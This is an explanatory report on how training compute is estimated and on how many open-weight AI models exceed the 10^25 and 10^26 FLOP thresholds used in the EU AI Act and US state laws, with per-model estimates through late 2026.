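# Counting open-weight AI models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute

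## What the two thresholds measure and which rules use them

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, using large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, so a FLOP figure here is a count, not a speed. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have chosen two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, to identify the models that should carry extra duties. Some of those models are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code.

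Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training begins, when there is no model yet to test. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Outsiders mostly have to estimate a model's training compute, as the research group Epoch AI does for its public database.

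### How to estimate training compute

The standard estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit of text in which developers measure training data, about three quarters of an English word. The 6 is about how many FLOP each parameter adds when a model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how the error in that prediction depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value. These two calculations each take about as much compute as the forward pass, so they add 4 FLOP.

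Training compute depends only on the product of model size and the amount of training data, so a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, the calculation is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta would have needed to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

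The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second, and utilisation of 38 to 43%. This gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 10 to 25% more than the formula gives. Work that the formula leaves out may account for some of the gap.

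One omission is attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Its cost grows with the length of the text. In a standard design it adds a fraction of roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of the training on stretches of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds about 4%. On stretches of 131,072 tokens it would add two thirds, but developers usually keep such lengths for a late and short stage. (The Commission's footnote on this point compares text length with the number of parameters, which looks like a slip for width: every modern language model would pass the test as written.)

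The formula also omits post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run, unless someone adds those tokens separately. Reinforcement learning is hard to add because the model generates many trial answers, and each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter before any learning happens. The total therefore can't be estimated from the token count of the main dataset. The formula covers only the tokens used to train the released model, so it also excludes any failed runs and small experiments, though a developer may abandon several attempts and run hundreds of experiments.

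Mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into blocks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters used for a token, the active ones, add to the training compute for that token. For example, a model that has a trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well under the European threshold of 10^25. Using the total parameter count would wrongly give 9 × 10^25. The Commission gives its formula in terms of total parameters, but only for dense models, which use all of them for every token. For other models, its general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, so only active parameters count.

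### The rules that use the lines

Six legal texts have used one of the two lines. The table gives their position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status | Does fine-tuning count? | Does revenue matter? | Developer who publishes weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes | No | Loses the open-source exemptions |
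| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Not specified | No | Same reporting duty |
| US AI diffusion rule | 10^26 | Withdrawn May 2025, before compliance was due | Yes | No | Outside the export control |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Heavier duties above $500 million | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes | Heavier duties above $500 million | No exemption |
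| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes | Heavier duties above $500 million | No exemption |

### 10^25 in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026). The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can restrict such a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

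The guidelines set out which compute to count. They do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. Discarded samples count too, so if a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included. If the developer merges existing models, the compute used to produce their weights also counts.

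Providers may leave some compute out of the total, which matters for models near the threshold. They may exclude evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments that only informed their staff. They may also exclude the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore be far below 10^25 FLOP even if its parent is far above it. Low-precision operations count in full, even though they cost less to run.

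Providers' compute estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in their own best judgement, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. Providers must make an estimate before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. They must also keep counting afterwards, because the guidelines treat everything the same provider later does to the model as part of the same model. A model released below the threshold can therefore cross it months later.

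Open weights make the most difference below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, where a developer can be exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to firms that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, charge nothing for the model, and license it so that anyone can use, modify and redistribute it. A model doesn't qualify if users need a separate licence once they exceed a certain number of users of their own, as Llama 3.1's licence requires above 700 million monthly users. Every provider, open or not, needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

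Above 10^25 FLOP, the three duties apply again, along with the systemic-risk duties. Strictly, the exemptions depend on the systemic-risk classification, not the FLOP count. A provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and if the Commission agrees, it removes the classification. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

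Open weights also let anyone continue training a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the modifier can neither find out nor estimate its training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP.

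The figure may change, because the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

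### 10^26 in the United States

The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more compute than that, including who held the weights, how the company protected them and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was provisional and applied until the department set its own technical conditions. The order did not exempt developers who planned to publish their weights, but it treated open weights as an unsettled question and asked the department to study them. The resulting report, in July 2024, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

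A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models above 10^26 operations but did not cover published weights. Controlling the export of a file that anyone can download would have achieved little. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, so each advance in open models would have loosened the control on closed ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. No federal rule has reinstated the threshold. A later executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

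California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois adopted the same threshold and counting method. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act dates from December 2025, but a March 2026 amendment rewrote it and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, replaced a compute-based definition of "large" developers with one based on revenue.

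New York requires every developer above 10^26, whatever its revenue, to publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for breaking these duties, up to $1 million for a first violation, also apply only to large developers under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A start-up with less revenue that released an open-weight model above 10^26 would therefore not face these penalties for neglecting its duties. Illinois adds annual independent audits for large developers from 2028, according to the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

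None of the three states exempts open weights. New York and Illinois define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes releasing its weights. The transparency report is therefore due by the day of upload. Illinois makes an exception for models supplied primarily for research, and a developer might try to bring a research-only release under it. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so this duty no longer applies to a model's weights once they are published. California has the same requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

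Incidents are harder to report, because a developer cannot see how others use downloaded copies of its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the terms agreed with the legislature when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. If an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, those terms let the developer's report describe the limits of what the developer knew. The amended act contains no such clause.

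People who fine-tune someone else's frontier model appear to fall outside New York's definition of a "frontier developer", which is a person who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. New York has no counterpart to the EU's one-third test. California's legislature acknowledged that a compute threshold can miss some risks. It warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, Emerging Technology Observatory copy).

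## How Epoch AI counts models above 10^25 FLOP, and which of them are open

Epoch AI began counting large models at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) listed 81 models above that level. Anyone could download the weights of 38 of them, but 86% of those 38 were trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. The largest of the 38 was Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well short of 10^25 and about a fifth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

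Another 86 models, slightly more than the number confirmed, might have exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but their developers had disclosed too little to estimate their training compute.

Rahman and colleagues went through leaderboards, ran news searches in 15 languages besides English, and searched Hugging Face, a large public repository of model weights, for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. The Chinese-language searches turned up many large models that were new to them. Open-weight models are hard to miss in a search like this because uploading the weights leaves a public record, but the search won't find a model that a company trains for its own use and never announces.

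### The search above 10^25

Epoch AI's published list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025. Epoch's researchers started with seven companies with enough hardware to train models this large (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and reviewed all their recent releases. They checked other developers more briefly and went through the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

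Epoch AI used benchmark scores to find developers it might have overlooked. On common benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese models, it used two Chinese leaderboards and a lower threshold, set by models it estimated at just under 10^25 FLOP.

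This method finds models that perform well for their time. It could miss a large but badly trained model that used more than 10^25 FLOP but scored poorly, unless the model came from one of the seven companies or attracted many downloads.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so the researchers compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. They included OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 in the count because these models produced better video than Movie Gen and came from companies with ample hardware. They found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model above 10^25 FLOP.

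Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. The researchers thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. For some of the 22, the estimated range included 10^25 FLOP. Others had no estimate, but they ranked high on a leaderboard and their developers had the resources for a large training run. The two that Epoch AI discusses by name, Kling and Seedance, are video generators. Some of the other 20 may be open-weight models, so the total number of open models above 10^25 FLOP could be higher than the number among the 33.

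Many of the 33 are uncertain too. A model is on the list if the researchers' best guess of its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, even when the plausible range extends below that.

### Estimating compute from test scores

The researchers calculated compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, or from the hardware and training time, where a developer had published them. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, are on the list because they were probably built on models at least as capable as others above 10^25 FLOP, and because their developers had the necessary hardware.

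Models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o fall between these two groups, because their developers published test scores but little about training. The researchers estimated these models' training compute from their benchmark scores, a method called benchmark imputation. For each of several benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute they knew. They then used each curve to find the compute that matched the score of a model with unknown compute, and took the median across benchmarks.

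This method is less reliable for newer models, because training methods improve and a newer model needs less compute to reach the same score. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the curves only to models that performed at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. They did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when answering and may score higher than their training compute would suggest. They also did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model was newer than those whose compute they had estimated this way and the result would probably have been too high.

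They tested the method by removing models of known compute from the data, refitting the curves and estimating the missing values. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. These are the individual results:

| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
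| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The true training compute of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B is about 20% below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate is 50% above it. If Alibaba had not published its training details, the model would have looked like another open-weight model above the threshold. The middle Llama 3 model was also below the threshold but estimated to be above it. The two models that were actually above the threshold were correctly estimated to be above it. Seven results are too few to establish a bias, but improving training methods would bias the estimates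 upward.

An average error of a factor of 2.2 is large enough to change which models are on the list. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each have an imputed estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and dividing that by 2.2 gives about 7 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades each record in its database by how far off it could be. "Confident" means accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" to within a factor of 30. The 2025 list labels nine of the 33 models high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative, and these labels appear to correspond to the same three grades.

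These margins are very wide if taken literally. A high-precision estimate must be at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its whole range to reach the European threshold, a low-precision one at least 10^26 and a speculative one at least 3 × 10^26. Only four of the 33 models meet this test: Grok-3, Llama 4 Behemoth, Llama 3.1 405B and, barely, Grok-2. But the grades are coarse, and an estimate calculated from a developer's own parameter and token counts is usually much more accurate than a factor of 3 suggests.

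### The open-weight models on the list

Three of the 33 models had downloadable weights in mid-2025.

| Model | Developer and release | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis of estimate | Grade | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia, June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision | Allows commercial use |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision | Allows commercial use, up to a limit on users |
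| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI, July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Details of an earlier model, training cluster and test scores | Low-precision | Non-commercial |

All three came out within about six weeks of each other, and the list includes no open-weight models released in the following year. None is near 10^26 FLOP. The only models on the list with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are closed.

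The total depends on what counts as open. Mistral's licence lets anyone download the weights but requires a separate agreement for commercial use, so counting only models that businesses can use freely would reduce the total to two. Excluding Llama 3.1 405B as well, because of its limit on users, would leave only Nemotron-4 340B.

In its April 2025 technical report, Huawei offered Pangu Ultra to its commercial customers but not for download, so it is not a fourth open model above 10^25 FLOP. Based on the report, its training compute was 6 × 135 billion parameters × 13.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. That is only 7% above the threshold, well inside the 30% margin that the European Commission allows providers, so Pangu Ultra would be a borderline case even if its weights were public.

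The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when the list came out, and Grok-2, whose weights xAI published only afterward.

### Why the open estimates are usually firmer

Two of the three open models have high-precision estimates, compared with seven of the other 30. Developers who publish weights often publish a technical report too, and anyone can count the parameters from the weights. The main unknown is then the number of training tokens.

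Nvidia reported training Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens. The model would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if the true number were under 4.9 trillion. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if Meta had overstated its token count almost fourfold.

Mistral Large 2 is much less certain, because Mistral did not say how many tokens it used for training. With 123 billion parameters, the model would need about 13.6 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 28 trillion to match the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out the day before. If Mistral used about as many, the total was roughly 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 2 is therefore plausibly above the European threshold, but perhaps not by much. The safest count for mid-2025 is two open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP and a probable third.

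Mistral Large 2's parameter count also puts a practical upper limit on its training compute. Ten times the central estimate would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold of 10^26. But a model of that size would have needed about 136 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^26, nearly nine times Meta's total. This check is not possible for a closed model whose parameter count is secret.

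Later revisions support this. By May 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which put it above the American threshold of 10^26, and lowered its estimate for Grok-3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26. It no longer gave any figure for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Claude Opus 4. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 had not changed, though Mistral's may have stayed the same only because no new information had emerged.

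### One count per training run

Epoch AI counts a large training run once, however many models it produces. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in three versions: a base model, one that follows instructions and one that scores other models' answers. Meta released a base and an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 405B, and Mistral updated Mistral Large 2 in November 2024. Counting each version separately would give seven open-weight models instead of three, even before including versions made by other developers. Several of these, including Nous Research and the Allen Institute for AI, have published their own fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, and there is no limit to how many more could appear.

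The researchers chose this rule partly because they expected that EU regulation would not treat ordinary fine-tunes as separate models. The Commission's one-third test for modified models is broadly consistent with that expectation.

The rule is harder to apply to closed models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have separate entries, although the researchers thought o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the list includes one large training run three times. The closed total may therefore be somewhat too high relative to the open one.

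### Newer data

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the group's work on the subject up to the end of October 2026, contains no newer count of models above 10^25 FLOP. However, Epoch AI updated its database's download files as recently as 16 to 24 November 2026. A March 2026 copy of the database on DataHub has the fields that a new count would need: one column for access to the weights and others for whether a model is, or may be, above 10^25 FLOP.

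The database's "large-scale" file suits a count of models above 10^25 FLOP because it contains models above a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The "frontier" file contains only models that ranked among the largest when they came out. That threshold keeps rising, so an open-weight model could pass 10^25 today and still not qualify. "Notable" models must meet at least one of several criteria, such as a record benchmark score, more than 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a development cost above $1 million. In principle, any known model above 10^25 should meet the cost criterion, because even 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth as much compute, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 prices.

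On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI released a comparison of open and closed models with the most recent published table that lists both training compute and access. The table has 12 models with estimates of at least 10^25 FLOP, counting each training run once. Two of them, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, are open. This is an undercount, even of the open models for which estimates exist. The table leaves out Nemotron-4 340B because it covers only models with benchmark results in Epoch AI's data, and it still lists Grok-2 as available only through xAI's service.

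A bigger problem is that the table has no compute estimate for several of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5. Among the open models with estimates below 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the closest to that threshold, at 9.7 × 10^24. Its estimate is graded "likely", so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and an upward correction of just over 3% would add it to the count. The table also predates Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026 and whose weights are now public, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

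## Open-weight releases since Llama 3.1 and their training compute

Most of the leading open-weight models released since Llama 3.1 405B took far less compute to train. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, while most of the later ones are mixture-of-experts models with far fewer active parameters. The table applies the standard formula, 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, to the developers' own figures.

| Model | Weights released | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Side of 10^25 |
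| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below |
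| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 | Below |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Spring 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Spring 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3% below, before omitted compute |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | Unknown | 1.0 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Almost certainly above |
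| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 52 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Qwen3.8 27B | By November 2026 | 27 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Probably below |
| K2-Horizon 375B | November 2026 | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below |

The figures in the two middle Kimi rows depend on whether training compute is counted cumulatively. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the original model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). It then trained the same model on about 15 trillion more, according to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). A cumulative count, which is what the EU and the US states ask for, gives K2.5 roughly twice K2's compute. Counting only the new training would put K2.5 at about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

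The largest model in a family doesn't always take the most compute to train. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (no relation to Moonshot's K2), describes a flagship with 375 billion parameters and a dense model with 32 billion. The dense model has more active parameters and was trained on more tokens (22 trillion), so its main run took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the flagship's total.

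The training compute of one smaller release, the Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), can be estimated in two ways. The model has 33 billion active parameters and trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers had planned for about 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that would be about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The second estimate is about 65% higher, but both are far below 10^25.

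### Llama 4 and Meta's later releases

Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on two and a half times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, but used about a ninth of the compute. Llama 4 Maverick is larger than Scout but took even less compute, because it has the same number of active parameters and was trained on fewer tokens.

Meta announced a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, at the same time, in April 2025. Behemoth was to have 288 billion active parameters, and Meta was training it on at least 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have been the largest open-weight model by training compute, but Meta postponed the release, and there is no sign that the weights ever came out. The timeline of key open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) runs to August 2026 and includes no Meta model after Llama 3.1.

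Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, so Maverick's public release indirectly drew on some of Behemoth's compute. Maverick's own training used well under 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission lets providers leave out a teacher model's compute. If that compute counted, Maverick would be far above the threshold.

Meta returned to releasing open weights in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranked it as easily the strongest open model made in the United States. Determining whether its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP requires its active parameter count and training token count, which the ranking doesn't provide.

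### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so the formula gives 9.70 × 10^24 FLOP. The shortfall from 10^25 is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to about one trillion more training tokens. Rounding can't close the gap on its own: 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would still give only 9.95 × 10^24. (DeepSeek's model card has the vaguer "more than 32T" tokens for both V4 models.)

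So the answer depends on what the formula leaves out, and DeepSeek published enough of the design to estimate most of it.

The 49 billion may include the input embedding, a table for looking up tokens that involves no multiplication. V4-Pro's table has about 0.9 billion entries, so leaving them out would lower the total by about 2%.

A larger correction raises the estimate. During training, V4-Pro also uses an extra module to predict the token after the next one. The layer sizes in the report already add up to roughly 49 billion active parameters without this module. If it has the same design as in DeepSeek-V3, it adds one layer and a second pass through the output table. Together, these would use about 1.8 billion parameters per token, adding nearly 4% to the compute.

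Attention also adds compute. V4-Pro compresses most of the earlier text, so each token attends to a short list of entries instead of every previous token. The model has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads of width 512, so each entry on the list adds about 0.016% to the compute. Every layer covers the most recent 128 tokens in full, which adds about 2%. Training begins with 4,096-token sequences, where the compressed entries bring the average list to about 390 entries and the total added compute to about 6%. The true figure for this stage is probably between 2% and 6%, because DeepSeek packs several documents into one sequence and tokens don't attend across documents. Later stages use longer sequences, so attention adds more compute.

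These add up to between 1.01 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP before any post-training. Rounding in the two published figures could change the total by about 2.5% either way.

Post-training can only raise the total. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one. It's hard to say how much compute this took. For comparison, the K2 Team fine-tuned its flagship on 330 billion tokens, about a third of what V4-Pro would need to close the original gap. The Commission's exclusion for teacher models might cover some of DeepSeek's specialists.

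V4-Pro's training compute is therefore probably just above 10^25 FLOP, although the usual formula puts it just below. The Commission's guidelines accept an error of 30%, so DeepSeek could defend either answer.

### Kimi K3

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 and a technical report on 27 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than three times as many as K2 uses and more than twice as many as V4-Pro.

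The model card (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*), Moonshot AI's launch post and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), give neither a token count nor a compute figure. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a close reading that goes through the report's 47 pages from architecture to post-training, doesn't give a token count either. Tim Rots rebuilt the model's architecture in code from the report, and his *Kimi K3* repository lists the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the four stages of context length, but no token count.

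The best available answer is a range:

| Training tokens | Where the figure comes from | K3's compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2's main run | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 16 trillion | Needed to reach the EU threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 30.5 trillion | Kimi K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 40 trillion | Llama 4 Scout | 2.5 × 10^25 |
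| 61 trillion | Needed to match Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 160 trillion | Needed to reach the US threshold | 1.0 × 10^26 |

K3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It would fall below that only if Moonshot had used no more data than for K2. Moonshot had already doubled K2's data for K2.5, and the technical report argues that open developers have neglected larger models and more data in favour of post-training. A reasonable central guess is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make K3 the largest open-weight training run since Llama 3.1 405B, though with about half as much compute.

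Moonshot also reports that K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times K2's. This claim is about how much performance Moonshot gets from a given amount of compute, so it can't be used to estimate how much compute Moonshot used.

K3 also shows how much an estimate can change when a developer publishes a single number. Moonshot did not give the number of active parameters at launch, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion. The official number was twice as high. With 50 billion active parameters, K3 would have needed 33 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, which would have made it as close a case as V4-Pro.

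### Other models without a token count

Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, the most of any model in the first table. A model trained on that many tokens needs about 42 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, so we can use that parameter count to roughly sort the remaining releases.

Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models"), a table from mid-November 2026, lists active parameters for the leading releases. Three models reach 42 billion:

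- Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, the same as K3. It is probably a further-trained K3, in which case it belongs to the same training run.
- Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion and would need 32 trillion tokens. The weights came out on 29 October 2026, after three weeks of extra training, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The extra weeks count towards the total.
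- Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion and would need 40 trillion tokens.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, just misses the test. If it is a continuation of GLM-5, Z.ai would have had to add about 13 trillion tokens to GLM-5's 28.5 trillion to reach the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B would have needed 62 trillion tokens in total, far more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3. The others in the table have 25 billion active parameters or fewer and are almost certainly below the threshold.

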